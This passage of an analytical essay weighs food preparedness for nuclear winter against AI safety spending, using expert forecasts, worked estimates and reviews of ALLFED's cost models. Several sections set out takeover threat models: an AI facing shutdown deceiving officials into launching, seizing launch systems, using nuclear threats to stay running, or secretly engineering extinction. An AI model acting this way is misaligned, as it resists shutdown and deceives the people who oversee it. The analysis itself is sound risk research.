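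Preparation for this kind of war should favour foods that people can produce with simple tools, and plans that still work without the internet. *No place to hide* notes that a large industrial base helps a country make food without sunlight but usually makes it more dependent on digital systems. Older equipment can help, as it did in Ukraine, where operators kept parts of the electricity grid running after cyberattacks by switching to manual control. AI could also help plan planting and deliveries if data centres survived and people still trusted its advice.

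Relief would be hardest if a hostile AI had caused the war and was still active. It could falsify shipping records, shut down power stations or turn governments against each other. Scattered farms would be harder to sabotage from a distance than a few large factories. But food of any kind would help only if the AI had been disabled, had limited reach or was not trying to kill the survivors.

These differences affect *L*, the number of people that preparation would save. If *w*ᵢ is the share of AI-caused nuclear winters that come from cause *i*, and *L*ᵢ is the number saved in each, then

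*L* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparation would save 1 billion people after an accident, 300 million after a war over AI dominance and nobody while a hostile AI was active. If these causes accounted for 30%, 60% and 10% of AI-caused nuclear winters, preparation would save an average of 480 million people. Applying the accident figure to all three causes would give an estimate about twice as high.

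## How much of AI risk runs through lost sunlight

The AI risk distribution is the range of bad outcomes AI might cause, from limited harm to extinction, each weighted by its probability. The larger the share of this distribution that involves a nuclear winter, the more food preparedness could reduce AI risk. Nobody has measured this share, but surveys of AI researchers, nuclear specialists and forecasters give some idea of its size.

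### War among the AI scenarios

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 people working on AI safety and governance who were contacted in August 2020. They assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and divided their probability for the cause among five scenarios and an "other" category.

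One of the five scenarios was a war between humans that would not have become an existential catastrophe without AI. Another was deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war, and the other three involved AI systems that pursued the wrong goals. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other". The median respondent gave the three scenarios about wrong goals a combined 50%.

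War therefore received roughly a tenth of the total, but only part of that tenth involves lost sunlight, because the countries might use engineered diseases or new AI weapons, and the catastrophe might be a permanent dictatorship rather than a famine. The respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. One respondent later recalled being unsure whether to count disasters that better use of AI could have prevented.

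### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

Nuclear specialists have made more direct forecasts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about larger disasters in a tournament with 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts. The table gives the median answers from both.

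| Outcome | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths, by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dead, by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts disagreed widely. For the first outcome, the middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Their median is equivalent to about 0.24% a year, roughly a quarter of the 0.9% that Barrett and colleagues estimated for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia alone.

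Such forecasts are hard to check. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. They also cite a 2005 survey in which 79 specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, though a single outcome can't show that 20% was too high.

A nuclear war could also kill 10 million people without darkening the sky. The experts thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of that many deaths, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five conflicts, including those between the two Koreas and between Israel and Iran. Either of those last two wars might burn too few cities to cause a severe nuclear winter.

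The superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would end in extinction, and the experts' answers imply about 7%. These figures come from dividing each group's extinction forecast by its forecast for a tenth of humanity dying. Much of the disagreement was about nuclear winter. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. Participants left some questions open, including how advanced AI would change nuclear risk.

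### AI's share of nuclear risk

If *P*₁ is the probability of nuclear war with AI and *P*₀ the probability without it, the attributable fraction is

*f* = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) ÷ *P*₁.

If AI raised the risk from 1% to 2%, half of the risk would be attributable to AI. If AI lowered the risk from 2.5% to 2%, the attributable fraction would be −25%, meaning that AI would on balance protect people from nuclear winter.

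Nobody seems to have asked forecasters for *P*₀, but Williams and colleagues asked something close to it. They described an agreement in which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would develop a shared way to assess the risks of AI in NC3 and suspend use of high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. No one in either group thought it would increase the risk.

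These figures are only a rough substitute for the attributable fraction. They may be too low, because the agreement would leave out four nuclear-armed states and do nothing about forged videos, faster conventional war or strikes on data centres. They could also be too high, because the agreement would remove only the risky uses of AI and keep the helpful ones, so the forecasts don't capture AI's net effect. Five rivals that cooperated on AI might also avoid wars unrelated to it.

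In the same survey, learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect would not have changed the median forecast, so fears about their survival may add less risk than some strategists expect. Superforecasters put the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by 2030 at 0.5%, and the chance of one launched in the false belief of being under attack at 0.1%. The experts considered the two about equally likely, which may help explain why they expected more benefit from limiting AI in command systems.

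AI could also raise nuclear risk by making conventional war more likely. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. If the overall risk is 5%, this implies a risk of 11.5% with an invasion and 2.8% without one. Suppose, as a guess, that the chance of invasion would be only 15% if the two powers weren't competing over AI. The nuclear risk would then be

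0.15 × 11.5% + 0.85 × 2.8% ≈ 4.1%,

and AI would account for about 17% of the total. The calculation treats the invasion as the cause of the extra risk, whereas the experts were only reporting how the news would change their forecasts.

It isn't certain that AI increases the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 54% expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely. Half of those who answered a question on AI in nuclear command were concerned about it, and 21% were positive. But respondents also saw a clear benefit in better monitoring and warning, and 59% supported using AI to verify treaties. If AI resolved more false alarms than it caused, or made an arms control agreement possible, *f* could be negative.

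The balance of opinion therefore suggests that some AI risk runs through lost sunlight, perhaps between 5% and 50% of it. If AI Frontiers is right that leaders won't hand launch decisions to AI, the top of that range is less likely, though AI could still lead to nuclear war through human decisions.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

The most useful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

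| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, which made it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI. Those who gave low shares thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

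This disagreement affects nuclear war more than most risks. If a president orders a strike after an AI system misreads a radar signal, one forecaster may call the result an AI catastrophe and another a nuclear one. The institute says its question covers catastrophes "directly caused by AI", which might exclude many wars that humans start. The published results don't separate nuclear war from disease and other causes, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to nuclear risk alone.

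Broader surveys of AI harm are even less helpful. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, even if nobody dies. A cyberattack on banks could cause losses that large without affecting harvests.

### A worked estimate

Combining these forecasts with the earlier evidence on soot and famine gives an estimate of how many people might starve in nuclear winters that AI causes before 2045. The probability of such a winter is the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, multiplied by AI's share of that risk and by the chance that the war puts at least 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. Multiplying this probability by the number of famine deaths in such a winter gives the expected deaths.

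| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 1% | 2% | 5% | Low and high are survey medians; middle is assumed |
| AI's share of the risk | 7% | 20% | 50% | Low and middle are forecasts about limits on AI; high is assumed |
| At least 5 Tg of soot, given such a war | 2% | 20% | 80% | Assumed |
| Famine deaths | 0.26 billion | 1.43 billion | 5.34 billion | Xia's team's figures for 5, 27 and 150 Tg |
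| **Chance of an AI-caused nuclear winter** | **0.0014%** | **0.08%** | **2%** | Calculated |
| **Expected famine deaths** | **3,600** | **1.1 million** | **107 million** | Calculated |

The famine deaths are for a world with no food trade and little adaptation, and preparation could save only some of these people.

The high result is about 30,000 times the low one. The next table shows which input matters most by changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their middle values.

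| Input changed | Expected famine deaths | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe | 0.6–2.9 million | 5 |
| AI's share | 0.4–2.9 million | 7 |
| Famine deaths in a nuclear winter | 0.2–4.3 million | 21 |
| Chance of 5 Tg of soot | 0.1–4.6 million | 40 |

The chance of soot adds the most uncertainty to the estimate, partly because its range is a guess and partly because researchers know so little about how modern cities would burn. Measuring the fuel in likely targets might therefore narrow the estimate more than another survey about AI would. AI's share is the only input that could be negative, which would happen if AI made nuclear war less likely. The calculation would then give the number of famine deaths AI prevents.

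The middle case is also not an average of the possible outcomes, so someone who finds its values reasonable should expect more deaths than it gives, unless the high values are almost impossible. A 1% chance that all the high values are right would by itself add 1.1 million expected deaths, as many as the whole middle case.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid AI progress and 1% with slow progress. The middle case gives a 0.08% chance of an AI-caused nuclear winter by 2045, which is about 2% of the first figure and 8% of the second. In the low case, the famine would kill about 3% of humanity, too few to count as a catastrophe in the survey. In the high case, the chance of nuclear winter is 2%, twice the survey's figure for all AI catastrophes with slow progress. Someone who accepts the high values must think that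 AI will advance quickly, or that the experts left out most wars in which AI plays a part.

So lost sunlight probably accounts for a few percent of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity. It could plausibly account for much less or several times as much.

### Whether nuclear weapons could end in extinction

Lost sunlight seems to account for a smaller share of the risk that no humans survive. RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined how AI might kill everyone through nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. According to The Sociable's summary, the report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

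Michael Vermeer, who led the work, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, and a few thousand people could eventually restore the species. People are too spread out to hit directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland with radiation. Attacks on the places with the most fuel for fires would still put less material into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

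The team found two other methods more plausible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also make the whole planet too hot to live on by secretly organising the production of a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases. Resilient foods would do little against either method, because an epidemic doesn't block sunlight and food made in tanks can't help people where it is too hot to survive.

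None of these extinctions could happen by accident, according to Vermeer. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the weapons or factories involved, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. A false alarm that sets off a nuclear war meets none of these conditions.

The survey figures also suggest that nuclear war is a small part of the extinction risk from AI. If AI accounts for a fifth of the nuclear extinction risk that forecasters estimated in 2022, the chance of extinction from AI-triggered nuclear war by 2100 is between 0.015% and 0.11%. Vermeer reports that forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 often range from 0 to 10%. If the true figure were 5%, nuclear war would account for 0.3% to 2% of that risk.

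Larger arsenals could change this. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an online essay, reaches a conclusion similar to RAND's about present arsenals. But in the discussion below the essay, its author accepted that the risk could grow significantly if countries built more or different weapons and combined them with other weapons of mass destruction. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so a large build-up is possible.

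Critics of the RAND study make a more basic objection, that an AI doesn't have to kill everyone to cause an existential catastrophe. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, soon surrendered. An AI that forced a similar surrender could keep humanity powerless permanently, or kill people later by whatever method it chose. It might also think of methods the RAND team did not.

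The objection is a strong reason not to use the study to dismiss AI risk in general. But it doesn't show that nuclear winter is likely to cause extinction, and it weakens the case for food preparedness. If AI can take permanent control by frightening or deceiving people, the worst outcomes may not involve famine.

### Why an AI might avoid nuclear war, or start one

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such an AI sought control, it would have good reason to avoid a large nuclear war, which would destroy the data centres and power stations it runs on and the factories that supply them. An engineered disease would leave this infrastructure intact, so an AI able to use either weapon would probably choose the disease.

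A simple comparison shows how strong this reason is. Let *s*₀ be the AI's chance of gaining control without a nuclear war, *s*₁ its chance with one, and *k* the share of useful industry that would survive. If the AI values control in proportion to the industry it would control, it prefers war when

*k* × *s*₁ > *s*₀.

Blouin and colleagues estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would cut world industrial output by at least 20%, which makes *k* at most 0.8. War would then have to raise the AI's chance of success by at least a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%. If the AI depended on American industry, which loses 58% of its output in the same study, war would have to more than double that chance.

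The loss of industry might therefore not deter an AI that expected to gain a great deal from war. An AI that thought its developers were about to shut it down might see almost no chance of success without a war, and so have little to lose by starting one. It could deceive officials into launching, or try to take over the launch systems itself. It might also set two governments against each other so that neither could organise against it. An AI with robots to maintain its hardware, or with protected data centres in a neutral country, would be less vulnerable to the damage.

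Nuclear threats would often suit an AI seeking power better than a nuclear war. If it controlled even a few weapons, it could try to use them to force governments to keep it running. After taking power, it might use some against military bases that still resisted, though nuclear weapons would be a poor way to find and kill scattered survivors. A few strikes on isolated bases would produce little soot.

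Nuclear winter therefore seems more likely to come from a war that humans start because of AI than from an AI's own plan. If an AI did cause a nuclear winter and still needed human workers, it might let food aid reach them, but the food would not put them back in control.

### The damage after the famine

A nuclear winter could also lead to an existential catastrophe indirectly, many years after the sky cleared. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a failed recovery, in which survivors never rebuild. Some risk researchers worry more about the kind of world that would emerge from a recovery. A war that ruined NATO countries and Russia could end much of today's international cooperation and leave one authoritarian government free to develop advanced AI with little opposition. In an all-out war, states might also release secret biological weapons.

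Sceptics reply that nobody has shown these outcomes to be likely. Most routes to a permanent dictatorship don't need a nuclear war, and few researchers have studied how a catastrophe would affect later AI development. A war that destroyed chip factories might even help, by delaying dangerous AI for years. But survivors who rebuilt in fear of their neighbours might take greater risks with AI.

The indirect danger could be larger than the direct one even if its probability is modest. In the middle case, the chance of an AI-caused nuclear winter is 0.08%. If 2–7% of such winters ended in extinction, as the 2022 forecasts roughly imply, the risk of extinction would be 0.002–0.006%. If a nuclear winter also raised the chance of a later existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, an assumed figure with no evidence behind it, that would add 0.008%. Both risks are tiny beside a 5% chance of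 extinction from AI, and only a much larger indirect effect would change this.

Food could reduce the indirect danger if it kept states from collapsing. A government that can feed its people has less reason to invade a neighbour for grain, and engineers who aren't starving can keep power stations and laboratories running. Nobody has estimated how large this benefit would be, and it would depend on which countries received the food. Feeding a poor neutral country might save millions of lives but have little effect on who develops advanced AI.

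### The outcomes that food could change

The next table arranges AI-related disasters roughly by severity.

| Outcome | What resilient foods could do |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack, fraud or a limited nuclear strike | Almost nothing, because most harvests survive |
| Small nuclear winter, about 5 Tg | Help some importers, though sharing grain and feed matters more |
| Severe nuclear winter, about 27–150 Tg | Save many people, possibly billions if trade and industry survive |
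| Collapse after a nuclear winter | Perhaps help societies hold together and recover |
| AI in permanent control, with people alive | Keep people fed if sunlight is lost, but not restore their freedom |
| Deliberate extermination by AI | Almost nothing, unless the AI fails before it finishes |

Resilient foods therefore matter most for disasters that would kill between a few hundred million and several billion people through hunger.

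Resilient foods might reduce the risk of human extinction in one unusual case. If an AI used both engineered diseases and nuclear war, isolated communities might escape infection but lose their harvests. Those that could grow cold-tolerant crops or seaweed without outside supplies would have a better chance of surviving, but only if the AI stopped working or could not reach them.

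## Whether food preparedness is a good use of money against AI risk

Even if lost sunlight accounts for only a few percent of AI risk, preparing for it could be a good use of money if the cost is low enough. The most detailed evidence on cost comes from Denkenberger and colleagues, who in 2022 compared estimates of how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar would protect if spent on a food programme or added to AI safety spending.

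### How the model works

They used a Monte Carlo model, which draws a value for each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, calculates the result and repeats this many times, in this case 32,000. There are two versions. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one, partly from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, chose the inputs for the other. The average values were:

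| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning, research and development | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of a full-scale US–Russian nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% fall in world harvests | 3% | 0.9% |
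| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 30% |

The programme's benefit is roughly the years it stays useful, times the yearly chance of the disaster, times the loss, times the share of the loss it prevents. For nuclear war, the survey version gives

20 × 0.6% × 42% × 30% ≈ 1.5%

of humanity's long-term potential, and Sandberg's version gives about 0.5%. The survey version adds another 2.3% from smaller shortfalls, which extreme weather, crop disease or a regional war might cause. Sandberg's adds almost nothing.

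The model's inputs imply that AI will reduce humanity's potential by about 5%. The model assumes that 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, and that each newcomer attracts others to the field. One more career in AI safety costs $6 million and reduces the risk by about 0.001 percentage points. These averages alone would put food preparedness even further ahead than the simulation does. Its lead is probably smaller in the simulation because some simulated cases have very few AI researchers, which makes each one extremely valuable.

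The next table compares food preparedness with AI safety spending beyond the first $3 billion. Confidence is the share of simulations in which food preparedness did more good per dollar.

| Money for food | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of about 2021 | 400 times as effective (98% confidence) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over the programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
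| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 3–4 times (93%) |

The estimated value of the next dollar is so high largely because of an assumption about diminishing returns. In the model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, which was less than $1 million at the time. If the field has spent $10 million since then, the next dollar is worth a tenth as much. Denkenberger accepts that the old figures for the next dollar are out of date and puts more weight on the results for the whole programme.

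### What drives the result

The survey version is most sensitive to how much a 10% harvest failure would damage the long-term future, while Sandberg's version is most sensitive to the yearly chance of nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues had to set three inputs in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's, to their pessimistic extremes before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. The result therefore looks robust, but only if the true values lie within the ranges they chose.

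The survey is a weak basis for those ranges. Only eight of 32 researchers replied, four of them had ties to ALLFED, and two of those four co-wrote the paper. An earlier version of the model, in Denkenberger's *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), used seven replies, which gave an average loss of 17% from a full-scale nuclear war. The eight replies in the published paper gave 42%. One more reply can't explain the increase, because even an answer of 100% would have raised the average only to 27%. Some respondents must have changed their answers, or different people replied. Confidence in the 100 millionth dollar rose from about 60% to 84% between the two versions.

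### What outside assessors found

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published three reviews of the paper by Denkenberger and colleagues, with overall scores of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Anca Hanea, a risk analyst, gave the 80 and found most of the modelling choices reasonable, though often unexplained. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave the 65. He did not feel qualified to judge the methods and disclosed that Sandberg, a co-author, was a friend and former colleague.

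Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the lowest score. He said Sandberg's version was in effect a survey of one person, who was also an author. He thought it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, especially as the model seemed to assume that food distribution would survive. He also objected to comparing food with AI safety, since food could look good merely because the estimate for AI safety was poor. He would have compared each programme with doing nothing, and thought it premature to move money from AI safety to food on the basis of this paper.

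The authors replied that they had never meant to take money from AI safety. They conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, put his own guesses into the earlier model and got about 50% confidence that food was the better use of the next dollar, compared with the original 95%. He strongly disagreed with ALLFED about the chance of cost overruns and how much its work would help in a disaster, but still found the case for an organisation in this field "relatively solid".

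In 2022 Marie Buhl of the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $10–100 million series of pilot projects for resilient foods. Buhl's central estimate was $260 million per 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The estimate took less than 20 hours of work, and Buhl placed little weight on it. The table puts it on the same scale as the other estimates, using the midpoints of the ranges in the 2022 model and treating lost long-term potential as existential risk.

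| Estimate | Cost of removing 0.01 percentage points of existential risk |
|---|---|
| Food, Sandberg's version | About $0.6 million |
| Food, survey version | About $1.6 million |
| Food pilots, Buhl | $260 million |
| AI safety, median in the 2022 model | $250 million |
| AI safety, a 2026 estimate that Denkenberger cites | $120 million |

By Buhl's figures, food preparedness is about as good a use of money as AI safety, or half as good, rather than 100 times better. The main reason is that Buhl gave a full-scale nuclear war a 0.12–2% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, whereas the survey version uses a range of 1% to 90%. Evidence on what happens to societies after such a war would therefore help settle the comparison more than better estimates of seaweed yields would.

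Vasco Grilo, then a contractor for ALLFED, estimated the danger to be far lower in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*. He put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.9 × 10⁻¹² a year, or one in 170 billion, and advised donors who want to prevent extinction to focus on AI. His figure is the geometric mean of a very low estimate from past wars and a higher one from a model of nuclear famine. The famine model assumes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world can't produce enough food, a figure Grilo based on the typical million-year lifespan of a mammal species.

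One reader objected that that lifespan tells us little about a species that is running out of food. Another pointed out that someone who sees even a 10% chance that the true risk exceeds 0.001% can't reasonably put it below 0.0001%. Grilo's figure is 600,000 times lower than the superforecasters', and he seems much too confident in it. But his advice doesn't depend on it, because the superforecasters also put the risk of extinction from nuclear war well below many forecasts of the risk from AI.

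The researcher Carl Shulman gave AI priority over nuclear risk in the discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, even though he thought a nuclear war could cause great indirect harm. He had favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI at the margin. He would judge measures that protect poor neutral countries from nuclear winter mainly by how many people they would save, like an ordinary health charity.

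### Cost per life saved

Food preparedness does well by that standard. In *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (2024), written for the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for cost-effective causes, Pinsent estimates that a $1 million campaign to persuade a few key governments to prepare would prevent an expected 6,000 deaths, or one for every $170. Pinsent estimates that this is about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Experts gave a two-person, five-year campaign a 25% chance of a significant policy breakthrough in one country.

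The estimate supports food preparedness more than resilient foods. In the discussion of *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, Grilo calculated that a breakthrough affecting only new or greatly expanded food sources would prevent less than 1% as many deaths in CEARCH's model. Nearly all the benefit came from trade, distribution and ordinary adaptation. He also cut the overall cost-effectiveness from 30 to about four times that of GiveWell's charities, partly because he thought CEARCH had overestimated deaths in mild cooling. CEARCH had earlier estimated that a trial of a single resilient food would be 14 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, but a comment on *Intermediate report on abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* reduced this to 2.5 times by using a lower probability of nuclear winter.

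ALLFED thought CEARCH had underestimated both nuclear risk and the value of research. Pinsent had put the yearly chance of a war involving the United States, Russia or China with at least 100 nuclear explosions at 0.1%, while ALLFED cited studies with estimates of up to 1%. Pinsent replied that the amount of soot mattered far more than the number of weapons. He also said that policy work would depend on ALLFED's research, although he would now fund policy first.

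Little of CEARCH's result bears on AI risk, because volcanoes cause most of the cooling events in its model. If we assume that nuclear war accounts for 40% of the benefit and AI for 20% of nuclear risk, only 8% of the benefit would come from preparing for nuclear war triggered by AI. Counting only that 8%, food preparedness would be about 2.4 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities by CEARCH's original estimate, but only about a third as cost-effective by Grilo's.

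### Higher risk, fewer years

In the 2022 model, preparation stops being useful once AGI arrives, because AGI would either destroy humanity or provide technology that makes food shortages easy to survive. In 2026 Denkenberger considered what had changed. AI safety would receive far more than the $3 billion in the model, so an extra dollar there would do less good. The war in Ukraine and AI itself had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war. But AGI might also arrive much sooner, leaving fewer years for preparation to matter. He concluded that the comparison between food and AI safety had not changed much.

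If the yearly chance of nuclear war is *p*, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. The table compares periods of 5 and 30 years. The last two columns include only wars that begin after the first two years, assuming preparations take that long.

| Yearly risk | War within 5 years | War within 30 years | After preparations, 5-year window | After preparations, 30-year window |
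|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 3.5% | 19% | 2.1% | 18% |
| 1.4% | 6.8% | 34% | 4.0% | 32% |
| 4.1% | 19% | 72% | 11% | 63% |

Doubling the yearly risk doesn't make up for shortening the window from 30 years to five. The yearly risk would have to rise about sixfold, from 0.7% to 4.1%, for the total risk over five years to match the original total over 30. A short window weakens Sandberg's version most, because it assumes the work stays useful for 75 years.

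Denkenberger's conclusion therefore depends on the growth of AI safety spending. Suppose the window shrinks from 30 years to 5, the yearly nuclear risk doubles to 1.4%, and total spending on AI safety is five times what the model assumed. The value of food preparation then falls to 36% of what it was, and the value of the next dollar spent on AI safety falls to 20%, so the value of food preparation relative to AI safety rises by a factor of 1.8. But if AI is also twice as dangerous as the model assumed, the value of AI safety work doubles and this relative gain disappears.

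If the period of risk is short, work that could help within months is more valuable. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest preparing to send national leaders information about resilient foods after a disaster, which would cost very little compared with a research programme. The risk might continue after AGI arrives, however, if rival states still had nuclear weapons and even more reason to fear each other.

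### Whether AI strengthens the case or counts twice

In the 2025 appeal for donations, Denkenberger argued that resilience could compete with AI safety even if AGI was near, because AI could itself cause catastrophes. This argument strengthens the case for resilience only if the estimate of nuclear risk doesn't already include AI.

The 2022 model relies on Barrett and colleagues' fault tree and on the decades without a nuclear war, nearly all of them before modern AI. An adjustment for AI is therefore reasonable. If AI now accounts for 20% of nuclear risk, a yearly risk of 0.7% without AI becomes

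0.7% ÷ (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.9%,

and preparing for nuclear war is worth 25% more. If AI accounts for half the risk, preparation is worth twice as much. Recent forecasts are different, because people who predict nuclear war today presumably take AI into account. Adding an allowance for AI to their figures would count the same wars twice.

Also, only part of the benefit of food preparedness should be credited to reducing AI risk. If AI accounts for 20% of the nuclear war risk, its part in the survey version is a fifth of the 1.5% from nuclear war, or 0.3% out of a total of 3.8%. That is about 8% of the benefit, though AI might also contribute to some of the smaller shortfalls. In Sandberg's version, AI's part is about 20% of the benefit. Counting only AI's part, the 100 millionth dollar spent on food preparedness would be about half as effective as AI safety in the survey version and 60–80% as effective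 in Sandberg's. The first dollars would still be more effective than AI safety if the model's other inputs are right.

The two kinds of work also overlap, because AI safety work that kept faulty systems out of missile warning would prevent some of the wars that food preparation is meant for. The 2022 model treats the two risks as independent, which is an acknowledged simplification.

### Whether preparation could encourage war

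Pinsent names two main dangers of preparing for nuclear winter. A country that expects to survive one may be less afraid of nuclear war, and its rivals could mistakenly think it is preparing for war.

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to measure the first danger, an example of moral hazard. Mikhail Gorbachev cited studies of nuclear winter as one reason for reducing Soviet arsenals. Those studies had raised the number of deaths people expected from a nuclear war roughly tenfold. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which the researchers estimate cut the potential damage by about 10%. They infer that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the programme's benefit, and the two versions of the model use 4% and 0.4%. These figures may be too low, because the same reasoning suggests that potential damage could rise by about 10% if preparation removed the fear of famine entirely.

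Preparation could still be worthwhile. If it prevents a share *m* of the harm from a war but raises the expected harm by a share *h*, it helps on balance when

(1 − *m*)(1 + *h*) < 1, or *h* < *m* ÷ (1 − *m*).

If preparation prevents 30% of the harm, *h* could be as high as 43%. If it prevents only 3%, the low end of the survey version, the limit is about 3%. Both limits would be lower if the harm included deaths from the explosions, which food can't prevent.

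Moral hazard should matter little in a false alarm, because leaders who think missiles are on the way would hardly consider neutral countries' food supplies. It matters more for a preventive strike on a rival's AI project, because leaders would have time to plan the strike. In the earlier example, leaders who saw a 50% chance that the rival would become dominant would accept up to an 8% risk of nuclear war. If food preparation made nuclear war seem a tenth less harmful, they would accept up to 8.9%.

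Pinsent replies that both dangers are unlikely to apply to broader work on food security. A plan that also covers volcanic eruptions and crop failures gives rivals less reason for suspicion. Preparation in neutral countries that import food is even less dangerous, because it doesn't protect a nuclear power from retaliation.

### The shift in funding

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated in their paper that AI safety was receiving about $10 million a year, and suggested that resilient foods should get more than that in the near term. But at the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had provided most of its money for years, would give it far less because the fund was prioritizing AI safety. In 2025 Denkenberger appealed for $800,000 to avoid cutting ALLFED's budget by half, and by November ALLFED had halved its team.

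Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had never given ALLFED a grant. Several of its teams considered the appeal and decided it didn't fit their work, though the foundation had given about $3 million to a Penn State team for research on emergency food. Denkenberger agreed that AI safety should get more money in total. He said ALLFED needed less than 1% of what effective altruists, who try to donate where it does the most good, were already spending on AI safety.

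Governments spend far more on preventing nuclear war than anyone spends on feeding its survivors. The US National Nuclear Security Administration alone had about $2 billion for nonproliferation in 2021. Denkenberger and colleagues see this imbalance as a reason to fund food preparedness, because the best opportunities in a neglected field are still available. Founders Pledge also suggests that nuclear donors fund work on what to do after nuclear weapons have gone off.

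But preventing a nuclear catastrophe also saves the people the explosions would kill. Suppose a catastrophe kills 100 million people directly and has a 20% chance of causing a famine that kills 1.43 billion. Famine accounts for 286 million of the 386 million expected deaths. A food programme that prevented 30% of famine deaths would cut expected deaths by 22%, and one that prevented 3% would cut them by about 2%.

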